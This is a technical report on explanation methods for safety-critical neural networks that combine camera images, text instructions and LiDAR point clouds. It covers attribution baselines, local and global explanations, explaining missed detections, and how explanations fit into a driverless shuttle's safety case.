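# Explaining Safety-Critical Neural Networks that Read Images, Text and Point Clouds, for Local and Global Decisions

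## Sensor networks and the basic methods for explaining them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which engineers set by training it on examples. Cars, trains, robots and medical devices use such networks to turn measurements into decisions. For example, a network might take a camera image and a laser scan and produce a list of pedestrians or a braking command. Nobody writes down the rules that connect the input to the output, and inspecting the trained values one at a time reveals very little about them. Explanation methods identify which parts of an input led to an output, or describe how a network behaves in general. Researchers developed the best-known methods mostly on photographs, documents and tables of figures. A driving network combines several kinds of input at once, so a method designed for photographs may not give meaningful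 explanations when part of the input is a cloud of laser points.

Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems*, calls a system safety-critical if its failure could kill people, destroy valuable property or harm the environment. His examples include medical devices, aircraft flight control and nuclear systems. By this definition, a pedestrian detector is safety-critical in a vehicle but not in a program that sorts holiday photographs. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, use the broader word "critical" for systems that directly affect well-being, life or liberty, so it also covers software that only advises a doctor.

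European law has a definition too. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, a component is a "safety component" if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to a recital, the provider determines the intended purpose, so the failure test matters a good deal. Systems that serve only convenience or efficiency fall outside the definition, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A network that smooths a vehicle's braking for comfort would presumably still qualify, since it could also fail to brake.

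Test results show how often a detector makes each kind of error, but not what it based a decision on. McDermid and colleagues mention a life-size picture of people in an advertisement on the side of a bus. A detector that mistakes the picture for pedestrians makes a false positive, and developers may accept many such errors to miss fewer real people. An engineer needs an explanation to learn whether the detector recognized a real pedestrian by her body or by the striped crossing under her feet.

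### Pixels, tokens and points

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A small driverless shuttle has a camera at the front and a LiDAR, a laser scanner, on its roof. Its operator has given it the text instruction "stop at the crossing". A pedestrian, half hidden behind a van beside the crossing, is about to step into the road. The camera records her head and one arm, and the LiDAR records 14 points on her. The shuttle's network has to decide about one element of the scene, by labelling her as a pedestrian, and about the whole scene, by braking.

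A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, it holds about 6.2 million numbers, including values for areas that contain nothing of interest. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, and image networks rely on this structure, which shuffling the pixels would destroy.

The instruction is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called its embedding. The order of the tokens matters because "stop, then turn" and "turn, then stop" contain the same words but are different instructions.

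The laser scan is a point cloud, an unordered set of points in space. Each point has three coordinates and usually an intensity, the strength of the laser light that came back. A file lists the points in some order, but the order has no meaning. The 14 points on the pedestrian, which amount to 56 numbers, can be listed in about 87 billion different orders, and a network should give the same output for every one. The number of points also changes from scan to scan, and there is no entry where no light came back.

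Cameras and LiDAR sensors measure light, whereas a person or program composes text, so text is not strictly a sensor reading. It reaches safety-critical networks as commands that a passenger or operator types or speaks, route instructions from a navigation program, or a doctor's clinical notes accompanying a scan. The words on road signs, however, arrive as pixels, which a network or a separate text-recognition program must turn into language. Fog or a dirty lens can spoil a measurement, but text can mislead even when every letter is correct. For example, the instruction "stop at the crossing" can mislead if roadworks have moved the crossing.

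Researchers use the term "modalities" for different kinds of input, such as images, text and point clouds. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021) note in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* that modalities differ in scale, format and how much they help with the task. The critical uses they survey include driving systems that combine camera, LiDAR and radar, and medical work that draws on X-rays, CT scans, heart traces and written reports.

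### Attribution and baseline

Most methods for explaining a single output produce an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard definition. For a network $f$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $f(x)$, relative to $x'$.

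The output here has to be a single number, and the explanation depends on which number is chosen. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph showing a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles contribute positively to the network's raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive contributes negatively to the odds of "passenger car" against all other classes. Both results are valid, so somebody must likewise decide for the shuttle whether to explain the score for "pedestrian", the margin by which "pedestrian" beats "part of the van", or the braking force.

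The baseline represents the absence of a cause. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's score is close to zero. For object recognition this is a black image, and for text it is a list of zeros in place of each embedding. They acknowledge that the zeros do not correspond to any real word, but defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

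*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image as other common baselines. It also notes that black pixels are themselves features of an image. Many methods give a part no credit when its value equals the baseline value. With a black baseline, these methods score the pixels of a pedestrian's pure black coat at exactly zero, however much the network depends on them. In a point cloud, setting a point's coordinates to zero moves the point to the origin of the coordinate system, which is often the scanner itself, instead of removing it.

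### Four methods

**Occlusion** is the simplest. The analyst replaces one part of the input with a baseline value, runs the network again and records how far the output falls:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$$

A part can be a pixel, a square of pixels, a word or a laser point. Samek and colleagues used squares of 32 by 32 pixels and moved them 16 pixels at a time, which gives a coarse map of relevant regions. The method needs no access to the network's internals, so it works even on a system available only through an online service. However, the training data may not have included images with a grey square over a pedestrian's head, so part of the fall in the score may be a reaction to the square itself. The method also removes only one part at a time, so it can underestimate the importance of parts that can replace each other.

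**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input value changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. They give the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy is to collect the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

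$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores then add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and the developer can check the result by comparing the total with the difference in output. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because its output was highly nonlinear. The method requires the network's gradients, and the line from baseline to input passes through half-faded inputs that were not in the training data.

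**LIME** fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The program makes thousands of copies of the input with a random selection of parts switched off (words deleted, patches greyed out), runs the network on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then looks for the simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum, that best reproduces the network's outputs:

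$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that shows which parts are still on, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight $z$ gets for resembling the original input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the number of parts in the explanation small. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

One test of LIME shows why people adopted it. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The LIME paper also describes a limit of the method. If a network labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the colour belongs to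 the whole picture.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to networks, with the parts of the input as players. Imagine adding the parts one by one, in some order, and recording how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

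$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $S$ is a group that has already arrived, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies four modest conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal scores, a part that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores of a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their scores.

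An exact calculation runs the network once for each subset of parts, so the number of runs doubles with each added part. The 14 points on the pedestrian take 16,384 runs, which is feasible. Sarpong and Commey note that exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts, and an image has millions of pixels, so programs use only a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a LIME-style fit returns Shapley values if the weights have one particular form, which gives the largest weights to copies missing almost no parts and copies missing almost all of them. LIME's usual weights favour only the copies close to the original, so LIME does not in general produce Shapley values.

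The formula does not define "only the parts in $S$ are present." The missing parts can be replaced with baseline values, or the output can be averaged over the values they are likely to have, given the parts that are present. Lundberg and Lee define their values the second way, but their practical approximation treats the parts as independent. For the shuttle that assumption is false, because the pedestrian's pixels and her laser points come from the same body. Specialists disagree about which option is right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour replacement, because averaging over likely values confuses correlation with cause, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that replacement tests a model on inputs that never occur. Replacement seems the more direct test of what the network computes, though a network's response to a pedestrian with pixels and no laser points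 may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the road.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. It divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, so the total stays roughly the same all the way to the input. The method requires access to the network's layers and a suitable rule for each type of layer, but it is fast. On one image network, Samek and colleagues produced 204 explanations a second with it, compared with 5.8 with integrated gradients and 2.4 with occlusion.

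### One small function, different scores

Samek and colleagues show that for a purely linear function, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, with a baseline of zero, occlusion of single features, integrated gradients, Shapley values and the basic form of relevance propagation all give feature $i$ the same score, $w_i x_i$. The methods' scores differ when features interact, and two inputs are enough to show how.

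Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths, from 0 to 1, of two cues for the pedestrian, say her head and her arm. Suppose that the detector's score is

$$f(a,b) = \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

which a single artificial neuron could compute. Both cues are fully present, so $a = b = 1$ and the score is 1. The baseline is 0 for each, and there the score is 0.

Occluding $a$ while leaving $b$ in place lowers the score from 1 to $f(0,1) = 0$, so $a$ gets an attribution of 1. By the same reasoning, $b$ also gets 1, and the attributions add up to 2 although the output is 1.

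Integrated gradients increases both cues together from 0 to 1. The score stays at zero for the first half of this path. In the second half, its gradient with respect to each cue is 1, so each integral is 0.5.

Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which $a$ and $b$ can be added. Whichever is added first contributes 0 and the other then contributes 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

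Whether occlusion counts double, and whether the other two methods correct it, depends on the score function. A second example is the score $\min(1, a + b)$, for which either cue alone is enough.

| Method | Both cues needed: max(0, a+b−1) | Either cue enough: min(1, a+b) | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | The loss if this cue alone disappears |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | The cue's share of the rise as all cues grow together |
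| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | The cue's average gain over all orders of arrival |

If the van also hides the pedestrian's arm, a detector that needs both cues misses her, while one that can work from either cue can still detect her from her head. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for both detectors, so those scores alone can't tell an engineer which is which. Occlusion does distinguish them, but it gives both cues a score of zero for the second detector, which a careless reader could take to mean that neither the head nor the arm mattered. Occlusion is the right method for finding out what would happen if a cue were lost, and either of the other two is right for dividing the detector's score among the cues.

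LIME's scores depend on its settings. Two cues allow only four copies: one with both cues on, two with one cue off, and one with both off. If the fitted sum includes a constant term and all four copies have equal weight, LIME gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for the first function. As the weight of the copy with both cues off approaches zero, the scores approach 1 and 1, the same scores that occlusion gives.

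Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation assigns half to each input because the function stays at zero if only one of them is raised from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

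The baseline can change the scores even when the method stays the same. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ from a baseline of (1, 0). Likewise, for the detector that needs both cues, if the baseline is a scene in which her head is already visible, the method assigns all the credit to the arm.

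Such disagreement is common outside toy functions. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a conflict between two attributions is evidence about the network only to the extent that both use the same baseline and the same way of removing parts of the input. Otherwise, the conflict reflects the analyst's choices.

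## Local and global decisions, local and global explanations

The words "local" and "global" can describe a decision or an explanation, and the two uses are independent. A decision is local if it concerns one element of the scene, such as a pixel, a laser point or a detected object, and global if it concerns the whole scene. An explanation is local if it accounts for the network's output on one input, and global if it describes the network's behaviour over a whole class of inputs. For example, labelling a pedestrian is a local decision and braking is a global one, but an engineer can ask for a local explanation of either.

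### Defining the two scopes

Let $x$ be an input to the shuttle's network, consisting of the image, the instruction and the laser scan from the same moment. A local decision is an output $f_e(x)$ for one element $e$ of the scene. A global decision is an output $f_{\text{scene}}(x)$ for the scene as a whole.

The scope of an explanation depends on a set of inputs. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define it for a network that predicts people's taste in recipes, and the definition carries over to vehicles. As in LIME, a simple model $T$ imitates the network $f$, but the region $A$ of inputs on which it does so can be of any size. $T$ is an explanation of $f$ on $A$ if

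$$L(T, f, A) \le \inf_{T'} L(T', f, A) + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Omega(T) \le \kappa$$

$L$ measures how badly a model imitates the network on $A$, the infimum is the lowest error that the candidate models $T'$ can approach, and $\Omega$ measures complexity. The analyst sets the tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$. For a local explanation, $A$ contains all inputs within a distance $r$ of the input being explained. For a global explanation, $A$ contains every input the network is supposed to handle. For a vehicle, these would be the inputs from its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work.

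This definition has two weaknesses. It compares $T$ only with other candidates, so the best of a bad set of models still satisfies it. It also needs a distance between inputs, and there is no obvious way to measure changed pixels, changed words and moved laser points on the same scale.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, connect the two scopes with a single formula. Their explanation is a small set $K$ of features. Its local relevance for an input $x$ is the probability that the network gives the same output for a random input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $K$:

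$$r_K(x) = \mathbb{P}\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_K = x_K\big]$$

The global relevance of $K$ is the average of $r_K(x)$ over all inputs. Suppose the shuttle brakes if there is a pedestrian at the crossing or an obstacle in the lane, and each is present in half of all scenes, independently. In the present scene, "pedestrian" has a local relevance of 1, because the pedestrian's presence is enough to make the shuttle brake. In scenes without a pedestrian, braking still depends on whether there is an obstacle, so the relevance is 0.5. The global relevance of "pedestrian" is therefore 0.75, which means that it fully explains the decision in this scene but only partly explains the shuttle's braking decisions in general.

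Most of the literature uses "local" and "global" to describe the scope of an explanation. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) refers to "local explanations specific to one or few samples", and *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) says that global explanations "describe the decisions of the entire predictive model". In Ward's safety guidance, *Interpretability requirements*, "individual (local) decisions" are decisions on one particular input, so braking once at one crossing would count as local, although the phrase sounds as if it describes the scope of a decision. Some papers use the words differently. *GIN-Graph* (2025), for example, which is about networks that process graphs, calls a small explanatory graph local and a large one global, although both describe the model as a whole.

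### The four combinations

In the table below, the detector is the part of the shuttle's network that finds and labels objects, and the planner is the part that chooses how to move. The answers are invented.

| | Local decision (labelling one pedestrian) | Global decision (braking) |
|---|---|---|
| **Local explanation** (this scene) | Why is there a "pedestrian" box here? *Her head and arm raised the score.* | Why did the shuttle brake now? *Because of the pedestrian, and the van made no difference.* |
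| **Global explanation** (all scenes in the design domain) | What does the detector use for pedestrians in general? *Upper bodies more than legs.* | What does the planner respond to in general? *People close to the kerb, whichever way they face.* |

An answer in one cell can't replace an answer in another. The detector may have labelled the pedestrian from relevant evidence while the planner braked for the van. A heatmap of the pedestrian's bounding box would then show nothing wrong.

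*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) has a similar table, which crosses local and global explanations with local and global "problems". But its global problems concern a property of the whole model and its local problems concern one data point, so the table doesn't distinguish between a box and a braking command.

Ward expects developers to need mainly global explanations, for design, and end users and accident investigators to need local ones. In *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (2021), Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues write that a lawsuit may call for both: a detailed account of the decision that led to the crash, and disclosure of code, training data or performance analyses. The bottom right cell of the table was the emptiest in driving research when Atakishiyev and colleagues surveyed networks that turn sensor data directly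 into control commands. They knew of only one global explanation for such networks, the testing tool DeepTest.

### Cases that test the definitions

An explanation of how the detector recognizes pedestrians covers many inputs but only one class. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) allows an explanation of a patient group to be called global if the group is treated as a population of its own, or local if the explanation is a collection of single cases. One workable test is to call an explanation global if it makes a claim about members of the group that nobody has examined. Under this test, 500 heatmaps of pedestrians are 500 local explanations, while the claim that "the detector relies on upper bodies" is a global one.

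The analyst also has to specify which objects belong to the class. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) averages heatmaps over all objects of a class that the detector found. The average for "person" is brightest over the upper body, but it excludes people the detector missed. If the detector misses people whose upper bodies are hidden, the average can't show that failure.

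An explanation might cover only one region of the input space, such as night scenes or crossings with parked vans. *VINE* (2019) calls such explanations "regional" and treats them as exceptions to the model's general behaviour. It argues that ten local explanations from a dataset of 100,000 records are too few to debug a model with, while a global summary sacrifices detail. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) likewise describes local and global as "poles of a spectrum". In the definition by Fossemò and colleagues, a regional explanation has an $A$ of intermediate size. Naming the region, such as "pedestrians at night", is more informative than arguing about whether the explanation is local or global.

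A ten-second video at ten frames a second is 100 inputs to a network that processes one frame at a time, and explaining all of them gives a regional explanation over a very small region. For a network that takes in the whole clip at once, the clip is a single input and its explanation is local. Many vehicles are between these two cases because they combine a single-frame detector with a tracker, a program that follows objects from frame to frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and calculates that five more misses lead to a crash. An explanation of any one frame accounts for only one miss, so to explain the crash, an investigator has to treat the detector and tracker together as the system and the sequence of frames as its input.

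*Per-Pixel Feedback for improving Semantic Segmentation* (2017) reports that, in a network that labels every pixel, masking the most distinctive parts of an animal changed the "cat" or "dog" activation at pixels outside the mask. The label of such a pixel is still a local decision, because a decision's scope depends on what the output describes, not on how much of the input affects it. A label map that covers the whole image therefore consists of many local decisions. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) treats the map this way, with one explanation per output pixel, and the analyst then takes a weighted sum of these explanations.

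### Which number to explain

An attribution explains one number, so "why did the detector find a pedestrian here?" is not yet a precise enough question. Petsiuk and colleagues write a detection as a list:

$$d = \big[(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2),\ O,\ (p_1, \dots, p_C)\big]$$

The four coordinates give two opposite corners of the box. $O$ is the "objectness", the probability that the box contains an object of any kind, and $p_1$ to $p_C$ are the probabilities of the $C$ classes. These numbers correspond to the questions of where the object is, whether there is one, and what it is. Some detectors have no objectness score and instead count an object as present if a class score exceeds a threshold.

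*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) explains the class score and each of the four box coordinates separately, so one pedestrian gets five heatmaps. Petsiuk and colleagues instead use a single number, the similarity between the detection they want to explain and a detection on an altered image. They multiply the overlap of the two boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together), the similarity of their class probabilities, and the new detection's objectness, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. If covering the pedestrian's arm leaves an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, the overall similarity falls from 1 to 0.36. A single number is convenient, but it doesn't show that the fall came mostly from the detector becoming less sure that anything was there.

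Even "the class score" is ambiguous, because a network first computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the gradients of the raw scores. For example, let $a$ be the visibility of the pedestrian's head and $b$ the brightness of the sky. One detector has the raw scores $z_{\text{ped}} = a$ and $z_{\text{van}} = 0$, and another has $z_{\text{ped}} = a + 5b$ and $z_{\text{van}} = 5b$. Both always give the same probabilities, but the gradient of the raw pedestrian score with respect to $b$ is 0 in the first and 5 in the second. A gradient-based heatmap of that score would therefore highlight the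 sky only in the second detector.

Probabilities avoid this problem, but they make the explanation fainter as the detector becomes more confident. With two classes, the gradient of $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.01 when the detector is 99% sure. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) says the choice "remains debated". The margin $z_{\text{ped}} - z_{\text{van}}$ seems better when there is one obvious rival class, because it equals $a$ in both detectors above and doesn't flatten out at high confidence.

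An explanation of braking can address either the braking force or the planner's preference for braking over driving on. The choice is harder for a planned trajectory, because it consists of many numbers.

### Missed objects

Suppose a network misses the pedestrian behind the van. If it labels pixels or laser points, it makes a decision for every one in the input, so her 14 points still have the label "van" or "road", each with a score to explain. But a detector produces the list of objects itself. If she isn't on the list, there is no $e$ for her, so $f_e(x)$ has no value and an attribution method has no score to trace back to the input.

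Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, call such cases "silent failures". They count an image as unsafe if any real person in it has no matching detection with an overlap of at least 0.5. Applying this definition requires knowing where the real people are. They also trained a monitor to predict which images are unsafe. The share of people detected rose from 64.3% on all test images to 84.5% on those the monitor accepted, because the monitor rejected many unsafe images, not because the detector found more people. The monitor's alarm is a global decision about the image and doesn't show where a person was missed, so a local explanation has no target.

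Petsiuk and colleagues get round the problem by supplying the missing object from outside. An analyst draws the correct box $d_t$, and the number to explain is the similarity $s$ between that box and the closest of the detector's candidate boxes $d_j$:

$$S(d_t, x) = \max_j\ s(d_t, d_j)$$

This number exists for any box, including one around an empty stretch of road. In one of their examples, the detector missed a backpack, but the heatmap for the correct box highlighted the straps. They take this to mean the network had picked up useful features and failed at a later step. A map with no relevant region would suggest the network had never learned them.

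Their claim that gradient methods can't explain a missed object, for lack of a starting point, seems too strong. Padmanabhan and colleagues start the gradient from the candidate box nearest to the missed object. In their example, the detector gave a motorcycle a score of 0.13, below the required 0.5, so the motorcycle was left off the final list but still had a score to explain. *Explain to Fix* (2018) has an example closer to the shuttle, in which the detector missed a partly hidden bus with a confidence of 48%. Two of the methods it compares gave negative scores to the car in front of the bus. Negative scores are probably the most useful part of an explanation for a missed object, because they show what counted against a detection.

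The right number depends on where inside the detector the object was lost. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced every missed object in COCO, a standard photograph collection, through two detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The third column of the table follows from their description of each failure.

| What went wrong | Share of misses (Faster R-CNN / RetinaNet) | Number to explain |
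|---|---|---|
| No candidate box covered the object | 20.0% / 5.9% | Objectness or overlap of the nearest candidate |
| The detector moved a good box off the object | 2.5% / 0.1% | Box coordinates |
| It scored a good box as background | 58.2% / 77.9% | Class score at that box |
| It chose the wrong class | 12.2% / 9.5% | Margin between the two classes |
| It deleted a good box in favour of a more confident, badly placed one | 7.1% / 6.6% | Difference in confidence between the two boxes |

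So in most cases there was a well-placed box, but its score was too low for it to be kept. The share of each kind of failure varies a lot with the setting. On images from robots exploring underground, 82.8% to 94.6% of the misses were objects scored as background, while on household objects held at unusual angles the most common failure was the wrong class. An engineer therefore can't assume that the class score is the number to explain.

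All these remedies need someone to point out the missed object, which is possible with annotated test data but not on the road. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) instead adds hypothetical objects to the scene and checks how the vehicle's plan changes. It focuses on frames that require braking and on the "decisive" object in each, which places the largest demand on the vehicle. The first draft of the detections contained that object in 84.8%, 90.2% and 70.4% of such frames on three driving datasets. Probing the plan and rechecking the places that mattered raised these figures to 92.3%, 96.5% and 96.3%. A hypothetical pedestrian could also serve as the target box for an explanation, because an engineer can check the detector's score at that spot without knowing whether anyone is there.

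## What a safety case needs from an explanation, and how it is tested

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the shuttle, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on one fixed route, in daylight, below 20 kilometres an hour. Its developers would support that claim with smaller ones, such as that the detector finds pedestrians at the crossings and that the brakes respond in time. They would support those with test results and analyses. An explanation of the network could be further evidence, but a safety case may not need one.

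### The argument for explanations, and objections to it

SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) argues that explanations are needed because testing cannot cover the operational design domain and a network has no written specification to check it against, so reviewers have to inspect the reasons for its decisions. SafeTRANS is a German competence cluster for transport safety, and the roadmap's contributors came from universities and from companies such as Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen.

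**Testing cannot cover an operational design domain**, because any such domain contains infinitely many scenarios. This is also true for ordinary software, but testers can divide its inputs into groups that the program treats alike and try a few from each. SafeTRANS sees no systematic way to form such groups for a neural network, because a seemingly insignificant change in the input can greatly change the output. Dangerous scenes are also the hardest to collect. For example, gathering enough training data on children running across the road may be very expensive or unethical.

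One objection is that testers need only a fair sample of the domain. If the shuttle misses a fraction $p$ of pedestrians, the chance that it misses none in $n$ independent encounters is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

which falls below 5% once $n$ exceeds about $3/p$. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttle misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, the operator therefore needs about three million encounters without a miss. At 300 encounters a day, one shuttle would take 27 years, but a fleet of 100 would take only 100 days. For a target of one in a billion, the same fleet would need about 274 years.

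This calculation assumes that future traffic resembles the sample and that the network stays the same. SafeTRANS points out that e-scooters appeared in cities between 2000 and 2020, and that pedestrian patterns would differ between data from Bombay and Berlin. Retraining also restarts the count, unless the developer can argue that the old results still apply.

Statistical testing may well be enough if the domain is narrow. SafeTRANS gives the example of line 1 of the Paris Metro, where the construction of the track and stations keeps people and other trains out of a driverless train's way. A shuttle among pedestrians has a much wider domain, but explanations don't cover it either, since each heatmap accounts for only one scene. They are more useful for choosing tests. If heatmaps suggest that the detector relies on upper bodies, an engineer should test it on people whose upper bodies are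 hidden.

**Networks lack a written specification.** Verification compares a system with an explicit statement of what it should do, such as the railway rule "Never two trains on the same track segment!" Nobody can write a comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian. Instead, the labels in the training data serve as the specification, which SafeTRANS calls implicit and incomplete. If annotators never labelled people half hidden behind vans, the data don't define how the detector should treat them.

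Engineers can, however, write a specification for the vehicle, or for a simple safety mechanism around the network. For example, they can mathematically specify and formally verify an emergency brake that triggers whenever something solid is within stopping distance. The safety case then depends less on the network. This doesn't help much with the pedestrian behind the van, because the shuttle has to slow down before she is in its path, and for that it needs a network that recognizes her.

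**Reviewers must therefore inspect the grounds of decisions.** SafeTRANS asks how people can trust a system with safety decisions if its reasons are not transparent. This is the weakest step in the argument, because if testing and specification leave a gap, the extra evidence the safety case needs could come from a redundant sensor or a monitor that recognizes unfamiliar inputs. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) calls explainable AI "an essential tool" for meeting the requirements of safe driving because it helps with debugging, auditing and settling liability. These are good reasons to use explanations, but they don't show that a vehicle needs them to be acceptably safe.

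A more serious objection is that an explanation computed after training may mislead. Because it is a separate calculation, it can look sensible while the network relies on something else. A reviewer who sees a heatmap covering the pedestrian may then approve a detector she should have rejected. SafeTRANS lists as an open problem how to know or measure whether an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. It also raises the question of what people would gain from an explanation of the model's full reasoning if that explanation were as complex as the model.

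Explanations seem best used to find faults. When LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on header words, anyone could confirm it by deleting those words and running the classifier again. SafeTRANS recommends a similar use during development, to reveal flaws in a trained model and guide its retraining. A heatmap that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, since there may be no experiment to confirm it. A safety case therefore shouldn't depend on the claim that the heatmaps look right, but it can reasonably include the claim "we found that the detector relied on the stripes of the crossing, retrained it, and confirmed the change on new images".

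SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project coordinated by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, worked on the same gap between deep learning and safety certification, using case studies from cars, railways and space.

### Six requirements

If explanations are to lead engineers to faults and help investigators after an accident, a method should meet six requirements:

1. Faithfulness: the explanation matches what the network computes.
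2. Stability: a second run gives the same explanation, and a small change in the input that barely affects the network's behaviour barely affects the explanation. Otherwise two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same braking.
3. Coverage of missed objects: the method can explain why the network did *not* detect something, since a missed pedestrian is usually more dangerous than a false alarm.
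4. Comparability across modalities: scores for pixels, words and laser points are on the same scale, so that an engineer can tell which input mattered more.
5. Both scopes: the method, or a set of methods, can explain local and global decisions, and can do so for one scene and for the whole domain.
6. A cost that fits the use: during design, a computation can run overnight. In operation, a shuttle that processes ten frames a second has a tenth of a second for each. An accident investigator can spend weeks on one scene, but needs the recorded inputs and the exact version of the network.

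Few methods are likely to meet all six, and not every use needs all of them. For example, an investigator studying one braking decision does not need an explanation of the whole domain. But every use needs the first two, and researchers have developed general tests for them.

### Testing faithfulness and stability

**Deletion and insertion curves** test whether an attribution ranks the parts of the input correctly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko used both in 2018 to evaluate RISE, a forerunner of the object-detection method that Petsiuk and colleagues published two years later. In the deletion test, the evaluator removes the part with the highest attribution, runs the network, records its score, and continues down the ranking until no parts are left. She then plots the score against the share of parts removed and measures the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means the score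 fell early. The insertion test starts with every part removed and adds the parts back in the same order, so a large area is good.

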